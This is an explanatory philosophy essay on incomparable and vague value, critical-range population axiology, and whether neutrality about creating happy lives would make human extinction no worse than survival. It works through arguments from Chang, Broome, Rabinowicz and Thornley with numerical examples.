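# Whether imprecise or indeterminate value can make every option permissible when human extinction is at stake

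## What does it mean for value to be imprecise or indeterminate?

Many ethical theories rank the possible outcomes of an action from best to worst, and hold that nobody should choose an option when a better one is available. Some philosophers think this ranking has gaps. On their view, two outcomes can fail to be equally good even though neither is better, or the word "better" can be too vague to settle how they compare. The usual examples are choices between careers, but philosophers have argued for similar gaps between larger and smaller populations, and between amounts of happiness and amounts of suffering. How bad human extinction would be depends on those last two comparisons.

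Suppose that a future in which humanity dies out is neither better nor worse than one in which it survives for another million years. One person works to prevent extinction, another ignores it, another tries to bring it about sooner, and another works only to relieve suffering. If none of them does anything worse than the others, and if it is wrong only to choose something worse than an available alternative, then all four act permissibly, though none is required to act as they do. Hardly anyone believes that it is permissible to try to hasten extinction. Either the theory of imprecise value does not imply that it is, or part of the theory must be revised.

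### Gaps in a ranking

The relation "at least as good as" is enough to define the other comparative relations. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) call A better than B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable when neither is. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for this last case, and reserves "incomparable" for a narrower one in which nothing positive can be said about how two things relate. The wider sense is the relevant one for permissibility, because neither thing is worse in any of the cases it covers.

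Incomparability is different from equality, although in both cases neither option is better. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. Suppose a small rise in salary makes the legal career slightly better than it was. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the legal career would now be better than the musical one, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. But the legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, and if it is not, the original two were not equal.

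Chang (2002) named this the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity*, using the example of a corporate lawyer and a philosopher, with $1,000 as the improvement. The argument has three premises: A is neither better nor worse than B, A-plus is better than A, and A-plus is not better than B. It follows that none of the three familiar relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between A and B.

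A small improvement to one option can leave neither option definitely better, but a large enough improvement makes the improved option better. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France, torn between staying with his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French Forces. Many versions of leaving can be ranked, from an easy crossing followed by useful service in the war down to a crossing that will almost certainly fail. Leaving is better than staying at the top of the ranking and worse at the bottom. In between is a band of versions where neither leaving nor staying is definitely better. Versions within this band can still be ranked against each other, since a safer crossing is better than a more dangerous one.

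### Incomparability, vagueness and ignorance

Philosophers who agree that such cases exist disagree about how to explain them. Raz held that in many of them it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good. Chang agrees but denies that this makes the options incomparable. On Chang's view, they may be "on a par", a fourth relation that can hold when the usual three (better, worse and equally good) do not.

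Chang's argument for parity assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart was plainly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang adds the principle that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. It follows that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, so the two are on a par. The principle is the weak point, because it resembles the premise of the paradox of the heap, that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, even though removing enough grains does. Chang argues that the likeness is only superficial. Whether two futures are on a par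 or wholly incomparable makes no difference to a rule that forbids only choosing the worse option. But Chang also holds that a choice can be justified only if the alternatives are comparable, and on that view a choice between futures that are on a par could be justified, while a choice between wholly incomparable ones could not.

Another explanation locates the gap in language. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting hairs does not remove them. On the theory of vagueness that Broome uses, a vague word has a range of sharpenings, which are ways of making it exact that fit its meaning. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. On some sharpenings of "better", the legal career is better than the musical one, and on others it is worse, so it is indeterminate which is better. But it may still be definitely true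 that one of the three familiar relations holds, because one or another of them holds on each sharpening.

If that is right, the small-improvement argument proves less than it seems to. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that three claims are consistent: it is indeterminate whether A and B are equally good, A-plus is definitely better than A, and it is indeterminate whether A-plus is better than B. The argument requires that A-plus is definitely not better than B, and merely hesitating over the two careers does not establish that.

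Broome goes further and argues that all gaps in betterness are vagueness. One of his reasons was a principle about comparatives: if A is definitely not better than B, while B is not definitely not better than A, then B is definitely better. Where the principle holds, borderline cases cannot occur alongside definite incomparability. Broome now accepts that it has counterexamples. One, from Luke Elson, concerns a traveller who prefers large countries to all others and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not the better destination, but it remains unsettled whether France is. Broome's remaining case rests mainly on the idea that the reason to choose an option should grow stronger as the option improves. A safe crossing to Britain gives the student more reason to leave than a risky one, even if both fall within the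 band. Vagueness accounts for this, since leaving is better on more of the sharpenings when the crossing is safe. If the options are definitely incomparable, both crossings seem to compare with staying at home in the same way. Broome grants that a defender of incomparability could account for degrees in some other way, so the point is only evidence for his view.

What follows about permission depends on which explanation is correct. Broome assumes that, when value settles the matter and there are just two options, a person may choose one if and only if the other is not better. Definite incomparability then makes both choices definitely permissible. Under vagueness, staying and leaving are never both definitely permissible in any version of the student's choice, and over much of the band each is a borderline case of a permissible choice. Applied to extinction, vagueness would leave it unsettled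 whether hastening the end is wrong, which is disturbing but would not establish that doing so is permissible.

Another explanation is ignorance: there may be a precise fact about which career is better that nobody can find out. Chang calls people who explain hard comparisons this way epistemicists, and offers several replies. Someone who has tasted coffee and jasmine tea, and finds that neither tastes better to them, hardly seems to be missing a hidden fact, even if a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. Another reply does not depend on a judgment about any particular pair. Chang varies a lawyer's salary dollar by dollar, from a figure at which law is better than philosophy down to one at which it is worse. If a single dollar cannot change law from worse to better, there must be some salary at which it is neither. The careers cannot be equal at that salary,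 because fifty cents more would then make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. This argument counts against epistemicism, but it again resembles the heap paradox, so someone who attributes hard comparisons to vagueness can accept that it does and still reject Chang's conclusion.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes "assertive" incompleteness, which remains after reasoning has gone as far as it can, from "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or reflection might remove. Someone in the tentative position may still have to act, and Sen thinks it reasonable to pick any option not judged worse than another. Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starved between two haystacks, should have eaten from either one, even though one may have been larger. Similarly, if there is a precise truth about extinction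 that we don't know, one of the four people in the puzzle may be making a terrible mistake, however reasonable the choice looked at the time.

### Valuations and maximality

Incomparability and vagueness can share one formal model. Call a complete way of assigning numbers to outcomes a valuation, and write v(A) for the number that valuation v gives to A. Instead of a single correct valuation there is a set of them. Then:

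- A is better than B if and only if v(A) > v(B) for every v in the set.
- A and B are equally good if and only if v(A) = v(B) for every v in the set.
- Otherwise, unless B is better than A, the two are incomparable.

Rabinowicz's version uses preference orderings instead of numbers. One thing is better than another if and only if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. He traces the idea to earlier work by Sen, where different orderings stood for different value commitments. On the vagueness reading, each valuation is a sharpening of "better", and the three clauses describe what is definitely true. The model does not describe ignorance, because under ignorance one valuation in the set would be true and the others mistaken.

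The two careers show how it works. The numbers are invented, and only their order within each column matters.

| Option | Valuation 1: income counts for more | Valuation 2: creative work counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Legal career | 10 | 6 |
| Musical career | 7 | 9 |

Law scores higher than music on one valuation and lower on the other, so neither is better. A rise in salary might lift law's scores to 10.5 and 6.2. As in the small-improvement argument, the better-paid legal career is then better than the original one, because it scores higher on both valuations, but it is not better than music, because it still scores lower on the second.

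In this model, betterness is still transitive, because if every valuation ranks A above B and B above C, every valuation ranks A above C. Incomparability is not transitive, since both legal careers are incomparable with music although one of them is better than the other. Adding even one valuation to the set can make a ranked pair incomparable, but adding valuations can never make an incomparable pair comparable. So anyone who claims that two very different futures are incomparable has to defend the particular valuations that produce the disagreement.

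Judging which options are permissible requires a further rule about how value bears on action. Under maximality, an option is permissible if and only if no available alternative is better than it. Sen contrasts this with requiring an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative. In the table, neither career is optimal, but both are maximal, so both are permissible. If the better-paid legal career is also available, music remains permissible but the original legal career does not, because the better-paid one is better than it.

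In Sen's own example, a man named Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, in an attack that would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Sen thinks Ashraf may reasonably choose either, but may not choose an outcome worse than both, such as the destruction of the whole of Iraq. When value is vague, maximality adds a substantive claim, that an option is permissible if no alternative is definitely better. Broome does not make this claim, and other critics want a stricter rule for incomparable options too. Where probabilities are also imprecise, there is a set of probability functions as well as a set of valuations, and one option is better than another only if it is better across both sets.

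### Extinction, existential risk and the priority of suffering

Human extinction means that no human beings remain and none will be born. An existential risk is any threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might cause extinction and how likely it is, counts certain lasting dystopias as existential, as well as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive.

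The broader term "existential catastrophe" can presuppose an answer to the puzzle. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several definitions, some of them based on a loss of expected value, that is, of value weighted by probability. If an event must involve such a loss to count as an existential catastrophe, then nobody can coherently ask whether an existential catastrophe might be no worse than its absence. Imprecise value puts in doubt whether extinction is such a loss. The term "extinction" leaves that question open because it describes an event without evaluating it.

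The person in the puzzle who works only against suffering may hold a suffering-focused view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses that label for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and notes that most of them allow other things to matter too. Someone can therefore prefer this work without believing that happiness is worthless. Knutsson and Vinding note that people can also reach such a view indirectly, for instance by combining other ethical ideas with the thought that adding beings to the world does not make it better. Rabinowicz defends a related idea in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), that adding a person with a fairly good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

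### From some gaps to universal permission

The claim that every option is permissible is much stronger than the claim that some pairs of options are incomparable, which a single pair of careers would establish. Under maximality, every option is permissible only if no option is better than any other. The four policies in the puzzle form six pairs, and this condition must hold for all six. If five pairs are incomparable but the valuations agree that one policy in the sixth pair is better, the other policy in that pair is forbidden. Similarly, in the earlier example of three careers, two of the three pairs are incomparable, but the lower-paid legal career is still ruled out.

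Taken literally, the strong claim that every option is permissible is almost certainly false, because some versions of a policy are worse than others. On any plausible valuation, a programme to prevent extinction that wastes half its money is worse than one that achieves the same result and spends that half on curing the sick. Each of the four broad policies might still be permissible if carried out well.

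Even that depends on all of a policy's effects and on how far apart the valuations are. If the absence of future generations is incomparable with their existence, hastening extinction would still normally mean killing people who are already alive, many of them painfully and against their will. Every reasonable valuation may count those deaths as a grave loss. Hastening extinction would then be worse than leaving humanity alone unless at least one valuation in the set counts some benefit of extinction as large enough to make up for the deaths.

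## Can adding happy people be neither better nor worse?

Besides killing people who are already alive, extinction would prevent future people from existing. How much worse this makes extinction depends on whether adding a happy life in itself makes the world better, and many people think it does not. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their attitude: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

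Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, uses "the intuition of neutrality" for the view that adding happy people is neither better nor worse. He shares the intuition but argues that we should give it up. To show how deeply people hold it, he points to how they value road safety. People saved by a safer road may go on to have children and later descendants, whose combined wellbeing will usually far exceed that of the people saved. Yet economists count the extended lives when they estimate the value of road safety, and Broome knew of none who had included the descendants. A shortage of resources doesn't explain the omission, because people who already exist use resources too, and societies spend heavily to keep them alive.

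Broome interprets the intuition as a claim about value, not duty. It compares a world with one extra person to a world without that person, where everyone else fares equally well in both. Philosophers call this difference a mere addition. The intuition has limits, since adding someone whose life is full of suffering makes the world worse, and some people think that adding someone with a wonderful life makes it better. The neutral range is the band of lifetime welfare between those extremes within which a mere addition makes the world neither better nor worse.

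Philosophers disagree about where the range begins and ends. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If the range began above zero, some lives would be good for the people living them and yet make the world worse, so Rabinowicz thinks there is strong reason to start it at exactly zero. Narveson's slogan, taken literally, sets no upper limit. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, points out that a range from zero to infinity would capture the common view that it is bad to create miserable people but not good in itself to create happy ones.

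### Why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good"

Three outcomes are enough to refute the obvious reading of neutrality, that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without. One person has a welfare of 5 in all three. A second person does not exist in (5, none), has a welfare of 5 in (5, 5), and has a welfare of 6 in (5, 6).

The obvious reading allows at most one neutral level, but the intuition was that there are many. If 5 and 6 were both neutral, then on this reading (5, 5) and (5, 6) would each be exactly as good as (5, none), and therefore exactly as good as each other. But (5, 6) is better than (5, 5), because they contain the same two people and (5, 6) is better for one of them and worse for neither.

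Incomparability removes the contradiction. If (5, none) is incomparable with both larger outcomes, nothing follows about how those two compare with each other, so (5, 6) can be better than (5, 5). In the same way, both versions of the legal career in the earlier example were incomparable with the musical career, although one version was better than the other.

### The critical-range formula

A simple formula turns this idea into a ranking of populations. Choose a number c, called a critical level, and let each life contribute its welfare minus c to the value of the world. Then let c vary over a whole range:

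Population X is at least as good as population Y if and only if, for every c in the range, the sum of (welfare − c) over everyone in X is at least as great as the same sum over everyone in Y.

Each value of c in the range gives one valuation, and together these form the set of valuations. In the example above, (5, none) has the value 5 − c, and (5, 5) has the value 10 − 2c. The larger population is therefore better when c is below 5 and worse when c is above 5. If the range includes values on both sides of 5, the two populations are incomparable.

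*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (Thornley 2022) compares one person at level 5 with three people at level 2. At c = 0 the values are 5 and 6, so the three are better. At c = 4 they are 1 and −6, so the one is better. A theory that uses only c = 0 adds up welfare, and so implies Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. A theory that uses only c = 4 avoids this, but it implies that adding a life at level 2 makes the world worse, and that for any number of terrible lives, adding enough lives at level 2 would be worse. With a range that includes both 0 and 4, neither population is better on every valuation, so neither theory's conclusion follows.

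If the range runs from 0 to 4 inclusive, someone added at exactly 4 contributes 4 − c, which is zero when c is 4 and positive otherwise. The enlarged population does at least as well for every c and better for every c below 4, so the formula ranks it as better rather than incomparable. By the same reasoning, adding someone at exactly 0 makes the world worse, even though that life is not bad for the person who lives it. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) define the critical set as the levels at which an addition leaves the two populations incomparable. Under the formula above, it contains only the levels strictly between the two ends. If X instead had to score higher than a Y of a different size for every c, the critical set would also include the ends. Rabinowicz used this stricter version and took it to be formally the same theory as the older one, but Bossert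 and colleagues show that the two coincide only when the range leaves out its endpoints.

They also explain why the critical set has to be an unbroken range. Suppose that adding someone at welfare level 1 or level 3 leaves the world incomparable with what it was. Adding someone at level 2 cannot make the world better, because adding someone at level 3 would then make it better too. Nor can it make the world worse, because adding someone at level 1 would then make it worse too. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) instead arrive at critical sets from axioms about choice under risk.

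### How neutral lives cancel losses and gains

The intuition seems to imply that we can ignore new lives when evaluating outcomes. The critical-range formula does not imply this, and neither does any other theory with more than one neutral level. Rabinowicz shows this with an example of four worlds and three people. A dash means that Cain does not exist.

| Person | World A | World B | World C | World D |
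|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cain | – | 1 | 3 | – |

Assume that levels 1 and 3 lie inside the neutral range and not at its ends. Moving from A to C costs Eve one unit of welfare and adds Cain at level 3. It looks like a change for the worse, but it isn't:

1. B is simply A with Cain added at a neutral level, so A and B are incomparable. In particular, A is not better than B.
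2. C is better than B. The same three people exist in both, Cain gains two units while Eve loses one, and welfare is more equal.
3. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, because C is better than B. Step 1 rules that out, so A is not better than C.

C is not better than A either. A is better than D, because Eve is better off and nobody is worse off. If C were better than A, it would also be better than D. But C is just D with Cain added at a neutral level, so it is not better than D. A and C cannot be equally good, because A would then be better than B. A and C are therefore incomparable, so Eve's loss no longer makes the world worse when Cain is added.

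Steele points out that, in the same worlds, adding Cain stops a gain to Eve from making the world better, even though his arrival is supposed to be neutral. Moving from D to B gives Eve an extra unit and adds Cain at level 1. If B were better than D, then C, which is better than B, would also be better than D. But C is not better than D, so B isn't either. Steele suggests that this may be the more disturbing half of the result.

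The formula gives A a value of 7 − 2c and C a value of 9 − 3c, so C has the higher value when c is below 2 and A has the higher value when c is above 2. The ranking of B and D also reverses at c = 2.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel good and bad changes that happen alongside it. The formula determines how much it can cancel. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4. A person added at level 3 contributes 3 on the most favourable valuation and −1 on the least favourable, so adding them can cancel any loss to other people smaller than 3 and any gain smaller than 1. Adding someone at level 1 can cancel losses smaller than 1 and gains smaller than 3. These amounts add up across people, so enough additions can cancel a loss of any finite size.

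Rabinowicz gives a larger case. Adam and Eve have excellent lives, at welfare levels 30 and 40. In the alternative, they are both at level 3, as are a hundred additional people.

| Critical level | Adam at 30, Eve at 40 | 102 people at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 29 + 39 = 68 | 102 × 2 = 204 |
| c = 3 | 27 + 37 = 64 | 102 × 0 = 0 |

The crowded world is much better at c = 1 and much worse at c = 3, and the two worlds are equally good at c = 2.36. If the neutral range includes levels both above and below 2.36, the near-total ruin of Adam's and Eve's lives does not make the world worse.

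This case depends more on the formula than the small one does. The steps above lead to the same result only if it is better to raise a hundred people from 1 to 3 than to spare Adam and Eve a combined loss of 64. Rabinowicz grants that some people will deny this, since each of the hundred gains only two units while Adam loses 27 and Eve 37. So how greedy neutrality is depends partly on how a theory compares populations of the same size. The critical-range formula ranks those by total welfare, which implies the result in the large case, but a theory that doesn't add up small gains in this way could avoid it. Rejecting that kind of addition doesn't avoid the result in the small case, where one person gains two units, another loses one, and the gain goes to the person who was worst off.

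### Is greed a fault?

Broome thinks that it is, because he holds that a bad thing and a neutral thing must together be bad. In moving from A to C, Eve's life gets worse and Cain's existence is neutral. If the theory implies that the two together are not bad, what it calls neutrality is not what people had in mind.

Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" can mean two things here. A neutral change might be one that leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case combining it with a loss should produce a loss. Or it might be one that makes the world neither better nor worse, which is how Broome himself introduced the intuition. A change of this second kind can leave the new world incomparable with the old one, so combining it with a loss may not make the world worse. Rabinowicz calls a neutral change strongly neutral if, whenever one world is better than another, the better world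 remains better after the same change is made to both. He thinks that adding people is neutral but not strongly neutral.

Choices that have nothing to do with population support his view. Exchanging a musical career for a well-paid legal one may make a life neither better nor worse, and a small pay cut is plainly bad. Yet the legal career with the pay cut may still be no worse than the musical career. Anyone who accepts the small-improvement argument therefore already accepts that a bad change and a neutral change can combine into one that is not bad. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2020) also discusses the greediness objection, and Thornley lists Frick, Rabinowicz and Gustafsson as philosophers who are willing to accept greedy neutrality. They have to give up Broome's principle, but that principle does not hold for incomparable things in general.

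Broome has a further complaint, which the distinction between two meanings does not answer. The intuition mattered because it seemed to let people assess a policy by its effects on those who exist anyway, alone. Greedy neutrality rules this out. A change in taxes affects how many children people have, the difference persists through later generations, and the resulting additions and subtractions may cancel whatever good or harm the tax does. Broome thinks the same would probably be true of global warming and the deaths it causes, and he finds that absurd. Rabinowicz still holds that a new life makes the world neither better nor worse, but he agrees that people assessing a policy cannot simply ignore added lives, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

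Broome's own theory has the same feature. It has a single neutral level, at which adding someone leaves the world exactly as good as before, but it is vague what that level is. If it might be 1 and might be 3, the table for Adam, Eve and the hundred newcomers applies again. The crowded world is better on one sharpening and worse on another, so it is indeterminate which world is better. Broome acknowledges that vagueness swallows losses and gains just as incomparability does. He replies that he never offered the vague band as an interpretation of neutrality, so he does not have to show that it behaves as neutrality should. This is a fair point about the intuition, but it does not make the verdict on the large case easier to believe, and Broome accepts that in practice the two accounts leave people with the same difficulty in choosing.

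In *Weighing Lives*, Broome also objected that it is ad hoc to call mere additions incomparable. Sartre's student is torn between his mother and his country, which are values of very different kinds, whereas adding a person to the world involves only more or less of a single value, whatever the value of people may be. Rabinowicz replies with his account of value, on which two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. One person might welcome additions above level 1 and another only above level 3, and neither need be mistaken. They will disagree about adding Cain at level 2, and if both preferences are permissible, the world with him is on a par with the world without him.

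This shows that incomparability does not require a clash between values. But it still assumes that the different thresholds are all permissible, and someone who thinks a happy life is plainly worth adding will reject the higher ones. Frick offers a different kind of explanation, on which the reasons for giving people good lives are conditional on those people existing. Frick compares these reasons to the reasons for keeping promises. People have reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that promises have this feature because breaking one is bad and keeping one is merely neutral. If so, the comparison supports neutrality about happy lives only for someone who already thinks happiness, like a kept promise, has no positive value of its own.

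Broome's remaining objection was that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. The top of the neutral range is surely vague, so suppose it is unsettled whether Cain's level lies just inside the range or just above it. Then it is unsettled whether adding him makes the world better. But if some lower level is definitely neutral, adding Cain definitely does not make the world worse, because his life is better than one at that level, and adding a life at that level would not make the world worse. By Broome's principle about comparatives, if the world without Cain is definitely not better, then the world with him is either definitely better or definitely not better, which contradicts the supposition that this is unsettled. Broome concluded that no level is definitely neutral.

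The argument depends on the principle, and the traveller's choice between Ireland and France already counts against that principle. Rabinowicz relies on a similar case from the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers differ only in rhetorical skill and it is unsettled whether that skill makes someone a better philosopher. In Cain's case, too, the two worlds differ in only one respect, which definitely doesn't count against the larger world and may or may not count in its favour. So a range can have vague edges and still have a middle that is definitely neutral.

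Qizilbash also defends parity against Broome. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, he distinguishes a version based on fitting attitudes from one on which the two worlds are roughly equal, and argues that both can meet Broome's objections. *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality* (2007) argues that parity may fit Broome's intuitions at least as well as Broome's own vague neutral level does. Rabinowicz thinks parity fits better in one respect, because a single neutral level, however vague, implies that only one way of ranking worlds is correct, which he finds dogmatic.

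Broome leaves open that someone who gives up the intuition could replace it with a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by choosing not to. This claim would protect their freedom without requiring the two worlds to be incomparable. But it permits them to choose the worse option, so it departs from the rule that doing so is wrong.

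### Thornley's objections to critical ranges

Thornley accepts that some populations are incomparable, but thinks that critical ranges put the incomparability in the wrong places. When two populations are the same size, the formula subtracts c the same number of times from each, so the subtractions cancel and only total welfare is left. Any two populations of equal size are therefore comparable, and so are any two individual lives. Thornley compares a turbulent life of great joys and great miseries with a drab one of muzak and potatoes. Neither seems better, and adding ketchup to the potatoes doesn't seem to make the drab life better than the turbulent one. If the two lives really are incomparable, a critical range cannot explain why, because the comparison doesn't involve adding anyone.

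Another objection concerns the edges of the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and compare one life at 4.01 with a billion lives at 3.99. At c = 4, the single life contributes slightly more than nothing, and each of the others contributes slightly less than nothing. So no number of lives at 3.99 is better than the one at 4.01. Thornley objects to where such jumps must occur, though not to the jumps themselves. One would expect them on either side of a blank life (one with nothing good or bad in it, like dreamless sleep), where happiness or suffering first appears. But a range contains more than one level, so at least one of its edges must fall elsewhere. Depending on where it falls, one life with two seconds of happiness might be no worse than any number of lives with one second each.

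The most serious objection is what Thornley calls Maximal Greediness. Suppose the range still runs from 0 to 4 and a blank life is at 0. One world contains ten people with wonderful lives at level 100 and 400 people at level 1, whose lives contain a little happiness and nothing bad. Another contains only one person, in torment at −100. At c = 4 the ten contribute 960 and the 400 contribute −1,200, for a total of −240, while the tormented person contributes −104. So the first world is not better than the second, even though it contains no suffering. Lowering the range does not help, because lives of pure suffering can then fall inside it, and adding enough of them to a terrible world makes that world not worse than a wonderful one.

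This is harder to accept than Eve's small loss. Rabinowicz's distinction explains how a neutral life can cancel something good, but it gives no reason to believe that a purely happy life can cancel the difference between bliss and torment.

Even without the ten wonderful lives, the 400 mildly pleasant lives are not better than the one life of torment. Gustafsson (2020), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, calls the general version of this the Weak Sadistic Conclusion: any population of bad lives is not worse than some population of good ones. He avoids it by adding a category of "undistinguished" lives, which are neither good nor bad nor neutral. If every life inside the range is undistinguished, no good life is neutral for the world, and the conclusion no longer follows. But on Thornley's analysis, Maximal Greediness remains, because it depends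 only on which lives fall inside the range, not on how those lives are classified.

Returning to a single critical level has its own problems. In a series of long, eventful lives, each worse than the last by the pain of one hangnail, some life would be just above the level and the next would not be above it. One life without the extra hangnail would then be better than any number of lives with it.

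Thornley's alternative, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, places the imprecision in how happiness is weighed against suffering within each life. In its simplest version, happiness has weight r and suffering has weight 1 − r, so a life's welfare is r × happiness − (1 − r) × suffering. One population is at least as good as another if and only if its total welfare is at least as great for every admissible r. In Thornley's example, r ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

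A blank life scores 0 for every r, so adding one leaves the world exactly as good as it was and cancels nothing. A life with some happiness and no suffering always scores above 0, so adding it is an improvement. A life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering scores −1 when r is 0.4 and 2 when r is 0.6, so a world with that life added is incomparable with the world without it. Lives like this one can still cancel losses and gains, but a life must contain some good to cancel something bad and some bad to cancel something good. The 400 pleasant lives therefore no longer count against the ten wonderful ones. The view also leaves the turbulent life and the drab one incomparable.

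But it brings back a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. If any amount of pure happiness makes a life worth adding, then enough lives of dreamless sleep, each with the pleasure of a single gumdrop, are better than any population of wonderful lives. Thornley accepts this and suggests that it seems repugnant mainly because people picture such lives as tedious, even though a tedious life would contain boredom and therefore suffering.

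The view also supports Narveson's slogan less than the critical range did. With weights between 0.4 and 0.6, adding a life definitely improves the world if its happiness is more than one and a half times its suffering. Adding many of the happy people Narveson's slogan was about would therefore make the world better. Only lives in which good and bad nearly balance would be neutral, unless the admissible weights vary much more than in Thornley's illustration.

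## Does neutrality about new lives make human extinction permissible?

Many people are neutral about creating happy people and also believe that human extinction would be terrible. Broome points out in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* that these intuitions conflict. Apart from the deaths that cause it, extinction is just a very large fall in the number of people who will ever live, so if changes in population are neutral, this one should be too. A theory on which new lives are neutral might still condemn extinction because of the deaths. Whether it does depends on how greedy the neutrality is, meaning how far neutral lives can cancel losses to other people.

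### Present deaths and future lives

Compare an outcome in which everyone now alive soon dies with one in which humanity survives and N more people eventually live, at an average lifetime welfare of w. Let B be the total welfare that people alive today would gain from survival. They exist in both outcomes, so the critical-range formula subtracts the critical level c for them equally often on each side, and the subtractions cancel. That leaves:

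Value of survival − value of extinction = B + N(w − c)

Dividing by N shows that survival has the higher value when w + B/N > c. So survival is better on every valuation only if w + B/N is above the range of c, and extinction is better on every valuation only if w + B/N is below it. If w + B/N falls within the range, the two are incomparable.

Suppose that each of eight billion people would lose 30 units of welfare by dying early, so B is 240 billion, and that the range is 0 to 20. These welfare figures are invented. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of a hundred trillion (10^14) future people if humanity stays on Earth. The last row of the table uses a much shorter future of ten billion people.

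| Future people (N) | Average welfare (w) | B/N | Survival minus extinction at c = 0 | Survival minus extinction at c = 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 15 | 0.0024 | about +1,500 trillion | about −500 trillion | Incomparable |
| 10^14 | 25 | 0.0024 | about +2,500 trillion | about +500 trillion | Survival is better |
| 10^10 | 15 | 24 | +390 billion | +190 billion | Survival is better |

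The eight billion deaths are equally bad in every row. But each future life at level 15 adds 15 to the value of survival on one valuation and subtracts 5 on another, so the valuations move further apart as the future grows, while B stays the same. With an average of 15, survival stops being better once N passes 48 billion, which would take less than four centuries at roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year. A long enough future therefore means that extinction no longer counts as worse, unless future lives are good enough to lie above the range. This conflicts with the usual view that a long future makes extinction worse.

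The result in the first row follows in two steps. The first step starts with extinction and adds a hundred trillion people at level 15.0024. That level is inside the neutral range, so the addition makes the world neither better nor worse. The second step takes 0.0024 from each new person and gives the original eight billion people back the 30 units they each lost. Total welfare stays the same, and the formula ranks populations of equal size by total welfare, so this step doesn't change the outcome's value. The outcome is now survival at an average of 15, which must therefore be incomparable with extinction.

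The argument does not need tiny losses to future people, which some might object should never balance eight billion early deaths, however many people bear them. Steele's general recipe for greediness starts by adding lives at the edge of the neutral range. In one such outcome, the people now alive die early and the hundred trillion future people live at 19.9. Compared with that outcome, survival at 15 spares each of the eight billion a loss of 30 but leaves each future person 4.9 worse off. There are 12,500 future people for every person spared, and each loses about a sixth as much as someone who dies early. If survival is worse than this outcome, it cannot be better than extinction, because the outcome is extinction with neutral lives added. To avoid this result, a theory has to hold that one person's loss of 30 matters more than a loss of 4.9 for each of 12,500 people. Some theories hold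 this, but the critical-range formula does not.

The valuation at c = 20 is also questionable, because it treats each life at level 15 as making the world worse by 5, even though the life is good for the person who lives it. Avoiding these lives is the supposed benefit of extinction that outweighs the killing. Hardly anyone who feels neutral about happy people thinks that such people make the world worse. Rabinowicz takes incomparability to mean that opposite preferences are both permissible, so on his account someone could permissibly prefer the death of everyone alive to a future full of people at level 15. A defender of critical ranges who finds that preference indefensible can lower the top of the range, but then fewer lives are neutral.

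Narveson's slogan sets no upper limit on the range of critical levels, and without one, survival can never be better than extinction if even one new person follows. However many future people there are (N) and however good their lives (w), some critical level is higher than w + B/N, and extinction scores higher at that level. Killing eight billion people would therefore be no worse than letting them live and having a single happy person born afterwards. This is very hard to believe. The two-step argument for it involves a single life at a level above 240 billion, so one could reject the argument by denying that any life could be that good. One could also give up adding welfare across people. Either way, an unbounded range combined with the formula is a poor basis for concluding that ending humanity is permissible.

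### Extinction without killing

Extinction need not involve any early deaths. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) discusses a case from Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse, because of the people who could have had good lives. He regards extinction as the worst outcome practically possible. In Roberts's version of the case, people now alive have a welfare of 8 without the pill and 10 with it, and future people would have a welfare of 10. If there are eight billion people now, B is −16 billion. With a range from 0 to 20, survival and the pill are then incomparable once the future contains more than 1.6 billion people.

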